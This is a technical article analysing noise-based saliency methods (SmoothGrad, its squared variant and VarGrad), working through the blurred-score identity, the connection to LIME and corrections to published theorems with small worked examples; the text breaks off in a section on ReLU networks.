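# Do noise-based attribution methods explain a model's decisions or reflect the noise?

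## What noise-based attribution computes and what is in doubt

Feature attribution methods aim to explain what a trained model did with a particular input. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "gazelle". An attribution method gives each pixel (or each input number, for other kinds of data) a value for how much it mattered. These values form an attribution map, which can be laid over the photograph as a heatmap. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) lists regulation, debugging and the search for bias among the reasons to want such a map.

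Some popular attribution methods repeatedly add random noise to the input and summarise how the model responds. Their maps tend to look cleaner than maps made without noise, but they also depend on random numbers unrelated to the model and on a noise level that the user picks. This raises the question of whether any such map explains the model's decision or mostly reflects the noise.

### From a class score to a saliency map

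Write x for the input, a list of d numbers x₁ to x_d called features. For every class c the classifier computes one number, the class score S_c(x), and its decision is the class with the highest score:

decision(x) = argmax_c S_c(x)

An attribution map is usually computed for one of these scores, most often the highest, so we drop the subscript and write S.

Papers differ on which number S is. A network first computes a logit for each class, a number that can be positive or negative. Softmax then converts these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Adebayo and colleagues take the gradient of the logit in *Sanity Checks*. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, assume that S is computed after softmax or a similar function. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) allow either in their review, *Gradient based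 Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. The choice matters because a class's probability depends on every other class's logit as well as its own.

Here, as in Seo and colleagues' work, "score function" means the class score as a function of x. Statisticians use the term differently, for the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density.

The gradient of S is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature:

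gᵢ(x) = ∂S/∂xᵢ

A saliency map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, taken at x. Entry i is the rate at which the score changes when feature i alone changes slightly. A single backward pass can compute all d entries.

A saliency map usually shows bright pixels scattered over the image, many of them in places where a person sees nothing relevant. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) considers two explanations. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful. Or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply with tiny changes in the input that its value at any one point means little.

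They had some evidence for the fluctuation. They moved an image in a straight line towards a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, which no human could tell from the original. The classifier gave the correct label all along the line, yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal. Such changes are not so surprising in networks with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. The logit of such a network consists of linear pieces, and its gradient jumps where they meet.

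SmoothGrad is based on the idea that if the gradient at x is erratic, an average of gradients around x might be more informative. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell beforehand whether the speckle in a saliency map came from the network or from something more superficial. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) raises the same doubt and leaves it unresolved.

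In this literature, "noise" can therefore mean either the speckle in a plain saliency map or the random numbers that a method adds to the input. The worry about noise-based maps concerns the random numbers.

### The procedure and its three statistics

The recipe is short.

1. Choose a number of copies n and a noise level σ.
2. Make n noisy copies of x. For each copy, draw a fresh random number for every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add it. Call the k-th list of random numbers εₖ, so that the k-th copy is x + εₖ.
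3. Compute the gradient of the same class score at every copy, with the model's weights fixed. Each feature now has n gradient values.
4. Reduce those n values to one number per feature.

The methods differ only in how they carry out that last reduction. SmoothGrad takes the mean:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of the squares:

SmoothGrad-Squaredᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)²

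VarGrad takes the variance:

VarGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ [gᵢ(x + εₖ) − SmoothGradᵢ(x)]²

A variance is a mean square minus a squared mean, so one identity ties them together, feature by feature:

VarGrad = SmoothGrad-Squared − (SmoothGrad)²

Seo and colleagues write VarGrad in this form, and Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, computes it the same way. All three maps can therefore be computed from the same n gradients. Computing the gradients for 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain saliency map.

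The statistics measure different things. SmoothGrad keeps the gradient's sign, so it distinguishes features that raise the score from those that lower it. But positive and negative gradients can cancel in the mean, and a feature with large gradients of both signs may end up near zero. SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this cancellation by squaring the gradients, but loses the sign. VarGrad measures only how much the gradient varies between noisy copies, so a feature with a large but constant gradient gets a high value from SmoothGrad-Squared and zero from VarGrad. It is not obvious that variation in the gradient measures importance at all.

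The origins of the two later methods do little to settle that. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced VarGrad in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They define it in one sentence as a variance analogue of SmoothGrad and thank Jaime Smith for the idea, but give no motivation or values for n and σ. Seo and colleagues then argued that VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the class score. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made VarGrad prominent by reporting, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, that it and SmoothGrad-Squared beat a random ranking of pixels.

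Hooker and colleagues describe SmoothGrad-Squared as an unpublished variant that was the default in the released SmoothGrad code. That code is now part of the *Saliency Library* from Google's PAIR team, where the smoothing function has a "magnitude" option that squares the gradients and is on by default. The SmoothGrad class in MONAI, a medical imaging library, has the same option and default. Xplique calls the squared version *SquareGrad*. A map labeled "SmoothGrad" may therefore show a mean of gradients or a mean of squared gradients, depending on the software used.

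The usual settings vary just as much:

| Source | Copies n | Noise level σ | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | 50 | 10–20% of the input range | mean |
| Seo and colleagues | 50 | 0.025 | mean and variance |
| PAIR, default | 25 | 15% of the input range | mean square |
| MONAI, default | 25 | 15% of the input range | root of the summed squares, divided by n |
| Xplique, worked example | 50 | 0.15 | mean square |
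| Captum, default | 5 | 1.0, whatever the input range | mean |

Some of these differences are harmless. MONAI's square root, for example, makes the values shrink as n grows but doesn't change the ranking of features. But for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, Captum's default σ of 1.0 is as large as the whole range and at least five times what Smilkov and colleagues recommend. Its default of five copies is also very few. Hooker and colleagues used 15 copies and credited that number to the SmoothGrad paper, though that paper's own comparison of noise levels uses 50.

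None of these numbers comes from theory. Smilkov and colleagues considered the quantitative evaluation of maps an unsolved problem, so they judged the maps by eye. Noise of 10–20% seemed to them to balance sharpness against the structure of the original image, though the best level depended on the input, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Choosing σ by appearance is understandable in a paper about visualisation, but it doesn't ensure that the better-looking map is more accurate.

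### Three complaints about the noise

Someone who objects that a map "only reflects the noise" could mean that it changes with the random seed, that it changes with the chosen level or shape of the noise, or that it would look the same for a different model. People conflate these problems, but a map can have one without the others.

Two runs of SmoothGrad on the same photograph with different random seeds give slightly different maps. This is sampling error. Each SmoothGrad value is an average over n noisy copies, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the gradients across copies divided by √n. That is about 14% of the standard deviation with 50 copies and about 45% with Captum's default of 5. One can check for this error by rerunning the method with new seeds or by comparing the map with one made from many more copies. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond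 to their settings, made the second kind of comparison. It held σ at 0.15 and compared each 50-copy map with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800 copies. The maps were nearly identical for networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations, but agreement was consistently lower for ordinary networks on all three similarity measures. So 50 copies can be enough for visual inspection and still leave measurable differences.

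Using more copies reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the effect of the noise level. With infinitely many copies, SmoothGrad would converge to the exact average of the gradient over points around x, and σ would still determine how widely those points spread. To test for this effect, one can keep the model and input fixed, use enough copies to make the seed irrelevant, and change σ or replace the normal distribution with another. The same study found SmoothGrad maps highly sensitive to σ. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats this kind of sensitivity as a defect, on the grounds that an explanation should ideally not depend on the settings that produced it.

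That seems too strict as a blanket rule. The average slope of a curved function over a wide neighbourhood can differ from its average slope over a narrow one, and a map that shows this difference reflects something true about the model. The problem arises when the order of the features changes with σ and nobody can say which σ is right for the question.

The most serious complaint is that the map would look the same for another model. An edge detector, a simple image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, involves no classifier, yet Adebayo and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks* that its output looks strikingly like some published attribution maps. Detecting this fault requires changing the model, not just rerunning the method with new seeds or a new σ. Adebayo and colleagues did this with two randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones,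 layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a fresh network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so that it fitted its training data without learning any real link between images and labels. A map that stays the same after such changes cannot explain what the original model learned.

An edge detector makes no random draws, so it would pass any test of seeds and noise levels perfectly while having no connection with the model. At the other extreme is a linear model, S(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. Its gradient is the list of weights w at every point, so every noisy copy gives the same gradient. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, the SmoothGrad map is then w itself. It doesn't depend on the seed or σ, and it changes whenever the weights do.

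One complaint can also make another harder to test. Suppose someone computes a map from five noisy copies of an input for a trained network and another for a randomised one, using different seeds, and the maps differ. The difference may be only sampling error, in which case the method has passed the randomisation test for the wrong reason. Using the same noise draws for both networks, or very many copies, removes that possibility.

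### A running example

A function small enough to work out by hand makes these distinctions concrete. Let the model have three features and let the logit of one class be

S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²

with x₃ unused. The input to explain is x = (1, 1, 1), where S = 3, and the noise level is σ = 0.5. The gradient at a general point is (2, 2x₂, 0), so the saliency map at x is (2, 2, 0). By that map x₁ and x₂ matter equally.

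Removal gives a different answer. Setting x₁ to zero lowers S from 3 to 1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it only from 3 to 2. Both answers are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and removal that of a large one. The slope for x₁ is 2 throughout, but the slope of x₂² falls steadily from 2 to 0 as x₂ falls to zero, so it averages 1.

Removing a feature also means choosing a value to put in its place. If that value is 0.5 instead of zero, the drops become 1 and 0.75, and x₁ no longer counts for twice as much as x₂. So even without noise, how much a feature mattered depends on the change being considered.

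The third feature, x₃, is a check. The score does not depend on it, so any nonzero value a method gives x₃ cannot have come from the model.

With σ = 0.5, about two thirds of the noisy copies have an x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, where the slope for x₂ ranges from 1 to 3. The slope for x₁ is 2 for every copy.

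## SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred score

For the function S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂², the slope for x₂ at a noisy copy is 2(1 + ε₂), which averages to 2. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives (2, 2, 0), the same saliency map as the plain gradient. The two maps match only because the function has no power higher than a square. In general they differ, and SmoothGrad is the plain gradient of a blurred version of the score.

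### The blurring identity

Define the blurred score at x as the average score of its noisy copies:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

E is the average over all noise draws. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents this averaging as an intuitive way to smooth a function and notes that S_σ returns to S as σ shrinks to zero. The operation is called convolution with a Gaussian. The "Gaussian blur" in photo-editing software is the same operation applied to neighbouring pixels within one picture, whereas S_σ averages the scores of many noisy copies of the original picture.

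Now move x a small distance h along feature i, writing eᵢ for the list with 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The blurred score changes at the rate

[S_σ(x + h eᵢ) − S_σ(x)] / h = E[(S(x + ε + h eᵢ) − S(x + ε)) / h]

As h goes to zero, the left side becomes the derivative of the blurred score. On the right, the fraction inside the average becomes gᵢ(x + ε), the gradient at a noisy copy. If the limit may pass inside the average, then

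∂S_σ/∂xᵢ = E[gᵢ(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right side, so apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map is the saliency map of the blurred score. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this as its first proposition. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reaches the same convolution by treating SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of an integral.

In the running example, the blurred score is 2x₁ + x₂² + σ². With σ = 0.5, blurring raises the score by 0.25 everywhere, for example from 3 to 3.25 at (1, 1, 1), so the gradient does not change. The blurred score, like the original, does not depend on x₃, so SmoothGrad gives x₃ exactly zero.

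### Kinks, jumps and absolute values

The limit can be moved inside the average if S is Lipschitz, meaning that for some number L, moving the input a distance h never changes the score by more than Lh. Every fraction in the average then lies between −L and L, however small h is, so the dominated convergence theorem allows the exchange. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution, gives a looser condition that lets the gradient grow as fast as a polynomial.

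Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that the scores of ReLU networks are generally not continuously differentiable. The blurred-score interpretation still holds. Linear layers and ReLUs each stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, so a network built from them has Lipschitz logits, and applying softmax keeps the scores Lipschitz. The gradient is undefined only at the kinks where linear pieces meet. These kinks have zero volume, so Gaussian noise lands on one with probability zero.

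The identity requires a score without jumps, and a gradient that exists almost everywhere is not enough. Let S be 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, like a decision tree with a single split. The gradient is zero at every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad returns zero at any noise level. Yet the blurred score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and with σ = 0.5 its slope at x = 0 is about 0.8. The jump doesn't affect the sampled gradients because it occurs at a single point that no copy hits.

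The identity also requires averaging the gradients with their signs. Smilkov and colleagues do this and treat taking the absolute value as a display choice. They preferred the absolute value for ImageNet photographs, where a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can give gradients of opposite sign. Taking the absolute value after averaging loses only the sign. Sarpong and Commey explain that taking it before averaging breaks the identity, because the mean of absolute values is not the absolute value of the mean.

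If S(x) = x² and σ is again 0.5, the blurred score is x² + 0.25. It has its minimum at x = 0, so its gradient there is zero. The gradients of S at the noisy copies of x = 0 are 2ε, which average to zero, but their absolute values average about 0.8.

With two features, averaging absolute values can produce a map that is not the gradient of any function. For S = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁) and the averaged map is (A(x₂), A(x₁)), where A(u) = E|u + ε|. If this map were the gradient of some function, its first entry would change with x₂ at the same rate as its second entry changes with x₁, since both rates would be the same mixed second derivative of that function. At x = (0, 1) the two rates are about 0.95 and 0.

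Squaring before averaging has the same effect, so the squared maps that Google's PAIR library produces by default are not saliency maps of a blurred score. VarGrad maps are not either, although Sarpong and Commey describe both SmoothGrad and VarGrad as estimates of a smoothed model's gradient.

### The same map from scores alone

The derivative of a convolution can be applied to either of its two functions. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) states the rule as (f∗g)′ = f′∗g = f∗g′. Differentiating the score gives the average of gradients, while differentiating the Gaussian gives a formula that doesn't use the score's gradients.

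Write p(e) for the Gaussian density of the noise. Its slope is −(e/σ²)p(e). For one feature, integration by parts then gives

∫ S′(x + e) p(e) de = −∫ S(x + e) p′(e) de = (1/σ²) ∫ e S(x + e) p(e) de

The boundary term vanishes because p shrinks far faster than a network's score can grow. With many features the result is

E[∇S(x + ε)] = E[ε S(x + ε)] / σ² = cov(ε, S(x + ε)) / σ²

This is the Gaussian form of Stein's identity. The last step holds because the noise has mean zero. A feature has a large positive value in the map if the copies whose noise raised that feature tend to have high scores. One can therefore estimate a SmoothGrad map from a model's outputs alone. This version of the blurred gradient exists even if the score is not differentiable. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) justifies exchanging the limit and integral for this version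 by bounding the differentiated Gaussian with a slightly wider one.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, use Stein's identity to connect SmoothGrad with LIME. LIME perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one with few features, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. The continuous version in their paper, C-LIME, draws its perturbations from the same Gaussian as SmoothGrad. It also drops LIME's distance weights, its penalty on complexity and its sorting of feature values into bins. What remains is ordinary least squares, which picks the b and w that minimise

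E[(S(x + ε) − b − w·ε)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[ε S(x + ε)] = σ²w, so w is the covariance divided by σ², which is SmoothGrad. A SmoothGrad map therefore lists the slopes of the best linear fit to the score over the noisy neighbourhood of x. The proof also covers noise that is correlated between features, with the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix replacing 1/σ².

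The result doesn't carry over to LIME with its default settings, because the bins and weights change the fit. But with equal noise on every feature, a squared penalty on the coefficients shrinks them all by the same factor and keeps their order. Agarwal and colleagues also state the theorem too broadly. They require only that the gradient exist almost everywhere and have a finite mean. The one-split tree meets those conditions, yet at x = 0 SmoothGrad gives 0 and C-LIME gives 0.8.

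SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation in expectation, but they need different numbers of perturbations to converge to it. Agarwal and colleagues trained small networks, with ten units per hidden layer, on simulated points with two features, company records with 15 features and online shopping sessions with 11. On all three datasets, the two methods' explanations grew more similar as the number of perturbations increased, and about 100 were enough for them to agree.

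We can learn little about images from that number. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and least squares cannot determine that many slopes from 100 copies. In their theoretical bounds, the number of copies grows with log d for SmoothGrad but with d log d for C-LIME, where d is the number of features.

In the running example, the average gradient for x₃ over 50 copies is exactly zero, because the gradient is zero at every copy. Estimating the same entry from scores, by dividing the sample covariance by σ², is typically off by about 0.4. This extra error arises only because ε₃ happens to correlate with the score in those 50 draws. A least-squares fit reduces it to about 0.1 by accounting for x₁ and x₂ at the same time. All three procedures estimate the same map, but with few copies the covariance and least-squares estimates can assign importance to a feature that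 the model ignores.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad to smooth the gradient with a Gaussian. But a year later, Seo and colleagues concluded that "SmoothGrad does not make the gradient of the score function smooth." They based their argument on a theorem about the mean gradient.

The theorem assumes that S has several continuous derivatives around x. The proof expands the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around x. For one feature,

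g(x + ε) = g(x) + g′(x)ε + g″(x)ε²/2 + g‴(x)ε³/6 + …

Then it averages over the noise. The odd powers cancel, because ε and −ε are equally likely. The even powers have known averages: σ² for ε², 3σ⁴ for ε⁴, and so on. With many copies this leaves

SmoothGrad ≈ g(x) + (σ²/2)g″(x) + (σ⁴/8)g⁗(x) + … + R

where R is the remainder after the series stops. With several features the series also contains mixed derivatives.

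This algebra is correct, but the next step has a problem.

Seo and colleagues argue that if SmoothGrad smoothed the gradient, its formula would have to contain a term for that smoothing. They find only the saliency map and a series of higher derivatives, and conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

There is no separate term because the whole series is the smoothing. Write Δ for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all features. The terms then collect into

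g + (σ²/2)Δg + ½(σ²/2)²Δ²g + … = exp(σ²Δ/2) g

The exponential on the right is the operator that solves the heat equation. Applied to a temperature profile, it gives the profile after heat has spread for a time σ²/2, which is the same as blurring the profile with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ. *Learning with Locally Private Examples by Inverse Weierstrass Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a series expression for this blur, which mathematicians call the Weierstrass transform. The result holds only for functions that grow slowly enough, and the growth rate limits how large σ² can be. The first correction already smooths the gradient. The gradient's Laplacian is negative at a peak and positive at a dip, so the correction lowers peaks and raises dips.

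A small case confirms it. Let S(x) = x⁴/4, so that the gradient is x³, and take x = 1 and σ = 0.5.

- The plain gradient is 1.
- Averaging the gradient over noisy copies gives E[(1 + ε)³] = 1 + 3σ² = 1.75.
- Blurring first gives S_σ(x) = (x⁴ + 6σ²x² + 3σ⁴)/4, whose derivative at 1 is also 1 + 3σ² = 1.75.
- In the series, g″(1) = 6 and all later even derivatives are zero, so the sum is 1 + (0.25/2) × 6 = 1.75.

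SmoothGrad is larger than the plain gradient here, so smoothing does not always shrink the gradient. It removes fluctuations over distances shorter than σ. For example, suppose S(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient, 1 + cos(100x), swing between 0 and 2. Blurring multiplies the cosine term by exp(−(100σ)²/2). This factor is 0.61 at σ = 0.01 and less than 0.00001 at σ = 0.05, where SmoothGrad returns almost exactly 1 for every x. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this kind of fluctuation causes the speckle in saliency maps.

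The ripple also shows why individual terms of the series are a poor guide to the map. At σ = 0.05 and x = 0, the ripple contributes 1 − 12.5 + 78.1 − …, which sums to nearly zero even though it contains large terms.

The series is an even worse guide for ReLU networks. The theorem requires S to have at least four continuous derivatives, and Seo and colleagues concede in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable. They cite results showing that networks can approximate smooth functions, but functions with nearly equal values can have very different higher derivatives. Away from its kinks, a ReLU network's logit has zero derivatives beyond the first, so without the remainder the series predicts that SmoothGrad equals the saliency map.

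That prediction can be badly wrong. For example, two ReLUs can compute S(x) = |x|. At x = 0.1 the gradient is 1 and every later term is zero, so the prediction is 1. But with σ = 0.5, about 42% of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the gradient is −1, so SmoothGrad is only 0.16. The blurring identity gives the right answer because it doesn't use higher derivatives.

The plain gradient of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while the SmoothGrad value passes continuously between them. Agarwal and colleagues claim more generally that if the gradient's length never exceeds G, the expected SmoothGrad map changes by at most G/(2σ) per unit of distance. Their constant is too small, since for |x| the map changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ at zero, above the claimed maximum of 0.5/σ. The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions where an integral twice as large belongs. Doubling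 the constant to G/σ corrects the bound, which still falls as the noise widens.

With a finite number of copies, the smoothing is incomplete. If we keep the same 50 noise draws while moving x, the SmoothGrad map of a ReLU network still jumps whenever a copy crosses a kink, but only by a fiftieth of the jump in that copy's gradient. These jumps don't make the 2018 conclusion correct, because it concerns large n.

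Wang and colleagues nevertheless repeat the conclusion without testing it in their 2024 review, four years after *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proved the identity that contradicts it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the identity and call the signed average an exact gradient of a smoothed model.

### The model that SmoothGrad explains

SmoothGrad therefore explains S_σ, and does so without distortion given enough noisy copies of the input. The map depends on the model because S_σ averages the model's scores. The noise determines how far from the input that average extends, and non-Gaussian noise also changes the shape of the blur.

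The SmoothGrad map also explains S if the gradient changes little within the range of the noise. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the SmoothGrad map and the saliency map differ by at most Kσ√d, because a noisy copy typically lies about σ√d from x. The maps can be much closer, since changes in opposite directions cancel. In the running example, the slope for x₂ varies from copy to copy, but its mean is exactly the slope at x. Such cancellation is not guaranteed, and for x⁴/4 the SmoothGrad map overstates the local slope by 75%.

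The two maps can differ without SmoothGrad being at fault. For the rippled line, the blurred slope of 1 predicts the effect of any sizeable change far better than the local slope does. For |x| at 0.1, neither slope is much use over a range of 0.5, because no single slope can describe a score that falls and then rises.

Treating SmoothGrad as a linear fit gives a way to tell these cases apart. The fit explains a share σ²‖w‖² / Var[S(x + ε)] of the score's variance under noise, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared SmoothGrad values. In the running example that share is 94%, so the map describes the neighbourhood well. For the function |x| at x = 0.1, it is about 7%. Estimating the share takes enough noisy copies that sampling error does not inflate ‖w‖², but the scores require no extra computation because the network already computes them to get each gradient. Their average also estimates S_σ(x).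 If it is far below S(x), the map describes a neighbourhood where the network no longer responds to the noisy images as it did to the original.

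## VarGrad and the claim that it is independent of the gradient

VarGrad discards the average gradient that SmoothGrad keeps and measures only the spread around it. Seo and colleagues concluded that "VarGrad is independent of the gradient of the score function", which would be odd for a method related to the saliency map. Their conclusion is right in a narrower sense than the wording suggests, though the formula they derived is incomplete.

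### The leading term

To see what VarGrad measures, expand the gradient's entry for feature i around x:

gᵢ(x + ε) = gᵢ(x) + Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεⱼ + higher-order terms

Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative ∂²S/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, one entry of the Hessian matrix H. It measures how fast the slope for feature i changes as feature j changes.

The first term, gᵢ(x), is the saliency map's value. It is the same for every noisy copy, and a constant has no variance, so it drops out. The noise values εⱼ are independent and each has variance σ², which leaves

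VarGradᵢ ≈ σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

For small noise, then, VarGrad's score for feature i is σ² times the sum of the squared entries in row i of the Hessian. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries, but VarGrad estimates these sums without computing any of the entries.

In the running example, S(x) = 2x₁ + x₂², the only nonzero entry of the Hessian is H₂₂ = 2. With σ = 0.5, VarGrad is exactly (0, 1, 0), because the expansion has no higher-order terms. VarGrad therefore gives x₁ the same value as x₃, which does not affect the score, even though setting x₁ to zero lowers the score more than setting x₂ to zero does.

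A feature can also get a positive value when the score has no curvature in that feature. For S = x₁x₂ the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the slope for each feature depends only on the other. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero, yet VarGrad is (σ², σ²). The map doesn't distinguish an interaction like this from curvature in a single feature, and it doesn't show which features interact.

### What "independent" can mean

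The core of the 2018 claim can be shown without a series expansion. Adding a linear function a·x to the score shifts the gradient at every noisy copy by the same vector a, so the spread of the gradients, and therefore VarGrad, stays the same. This is true for any σ and any noise distribution, and even for a handful of copies if the noise draws are the same before and after the change.

The saliency map and SmoothGrad both shift by a. We can choose a to produce any saliency map at x, including a blank one if a cancels the gradient there. So we can't infer anything about the saliency map at an input from its VarGrad map alone. If we replace 2x₁ with 200x₁ in the running example, VarGrad is still (0, 1, 0).

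But VarGrad does depend on how the gradient changes around x, because it is computed entirely from that. It also depends on the model, since replacing x₂² with 3x₂² changes the map from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 9, 0). VarGrad is independent only of the gradient's value at one point, provided that everything about how the gradient changes stays fixed.

Seo and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that "the result of VarGrad is not related to the saliency map." That doesn't follow, because two quantities that can vary separately in principle can still be correlated in trained models. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless repeat the claim of independence without qualification in the appendix to *Sanity Checks*.

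Their own paper uses a linear function to motivate the test that randomises a model's weights. The function's saliency map changes whenever the weights do, but its VarGrad map is zero for every choice of weights, so VarGrad would fail the test completely. Independence from the gradient can therefore make VarGrad miss everything a model has learned, though this example doesn't settle how well it works on deep networks, which are not linear.

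### The missing terms in the published formula

Theorem 2 of Seo and colleagues extends the leading term to a full series. It assumes that S has l + 2 continuous derivatives, where l is an even number, and that there are many noisy copies. For a single feature it amounts to

VarGrad ≈ Σₖ [g⁽ᵏ⁾(x)/k!]² Var(εᵏ) + remainder, with k running from 1 to l

Here g⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th derivative of the gradient. With many features, the terms contain mixed partial derivatives and products of noise values, but they still have the form of a squared coefficient times a variance. The sum starts at k = 1, and g⁽¹⁾ is a second derivative of the score, so no first derivative appears. They take this as evidence that VarGrad is independent of the gradient.

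The formula leaves out some covariances. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of terms. The proof covers pairs that combine an odd power of the noise with an even one, which are uncorrelated, and pairs that involve the remainder. It omits pairs of different odd powers and pairs of different even powers, which are correlated. For instance, ε and ε³ always have the same sign, and their covariance is E[ε⁴] = 3σ⁴.

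The function S(x) = x⁴/4 at x = 1 is enough to show the effect. The gradient at a noisy copy is

(1 + ε)³ = 1 + 3ε + 3ε² + ε³

and its variance with σ = 0.5 has four parts:

| Source | Contribution | Value at σ = 0.5 | In the published formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3ε | 9σ² | 2.25 | yes |
| 3ε² | 18σ⁴ | 1.125 | yes |
| ε³ | 15σ⁶ | 0.234 | yes |
| covariance of 3ε and ε³, counted twice | 18σ⁴ | 1.125 | no |

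The true variance is 9σ² + 36σ⁴ + 15σ⁶ = 4.73, but the formula gives 3.61. Anyone can check the true variance by drawing a million values of ε, cubing 1 + ε and computing the variance of the results.

With l = 4, the remainder can't make up the difference, because the series contains every term of this polynomial and the remainder is zero. With l = 2, the total is correct, because ε³ is part of the remainder and the proof counts the remainder's covariance with 3ε. The theorem fails once the series is long enough to include two powers of the same parity.

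The series can also overestimate the variance. If S(x) = −cos x, the gradient is sin x. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the true variance is 0.43, but the full published series adds up to 1.49. This is impossible for a gradient that stays between −1 and 1, whose variance can be at most 1. Seo and colleagues did not check their series numerically because they considered it intractable to compute directly. An image input gives far too many higher-order partial derivatives, but a function of one variable avoids this problem.

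The main conclusion, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, holds despite the faulty formula. The missing covariances are between higher-order terms. The saliency value is the constant 1 at the start of the expansion, and a constant has zero covariance with everything.

The formula itself can be repaired by replacing plain powers with Hermite polynomials. As *On the Approximation Accuracy of Gaussian Variational Inference* (2023) sets out in a short primer, the first few are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and any two of them are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes exactly the part of z³ that moves with z. The cross terms then vanish and, for one feature, the variance becomes

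VarGrad = Σₖ (σ²ᵏ/k!) · (E[g⁽ᵏ⁾(x + ε)])²

*Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009), a mathematics paper unrelated to attribution, proves a series of this type for smooth functions of many Gaussian variables. Its derivatives are averaged over the noisy copies, whereas the published formula evaluates them at x. For the example above, the three terms are 3.516, 1.125 and 0.094, which sum to the correct value of 4.73.

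Every term in the repaired series is a square, so dropping some of them gives a lower bound. Keeping only the first gives

VarGradᵢ ≥ σ² Σⱼ (E[Hᵢⱼ(x + ε)])²

An upper bound comes from the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) states for any continuously differentiable function. It says that the variance of a function of standard normal variables is at most the average squared length of its gradient. Applied to gᵢ, with the noise scaled to σ, this gives

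VarGradᵢ ≤ σ² Σⱼ E[Hᵢⱼ(x + ε)²]

For x⁴/4, the two bounds are 3.52 and 6.05, and the true value is 4.73. For smooth scores, VarGrad can therefore fairly be described as a measure of curvature, provided that this means curvature across the whole neighbourhood the noise covers.

### ReLU networks have no curvature to measure

A ReLU network's logit is piecewise linear, so the leading term σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² and every other term in the published series are zero at almost every input.

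VarGrad is not zero, though, as a single unit shows. Let S(x) = ReLU(w·x + b). The gradient for feature i is wᵢ if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Write t for the distance from x to the kink divided by σ, with a positive sign if the unit is on at x:

t = (w·x + b) / (σ‖w‖)

A noisy copy turns the unit on with probability Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The gradient is then wᵢ times a biased coin toss, and its variance is

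VarGradᵢ = wᵢ² Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))

The variance is wᵢ²/4 at the kink and falls to 0.13wᵢ² at one noise standard deviation from it, 0.022wᵢ² at two and 0.0013wᵢ² at three. For a ReLU unit, VarGrad measures how often the noise switches the unit on or off, and how much the slope changes when it does.

The series still fails when the network is replaced with a smooth approximation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which proposes a Hessian-based method for measuring feature interactions, replaces each ReLU in a trained network with SoftPlus. SoftPlus is a smooth curve with adjustable sharpness β, and it approaches ReLU as β grows.

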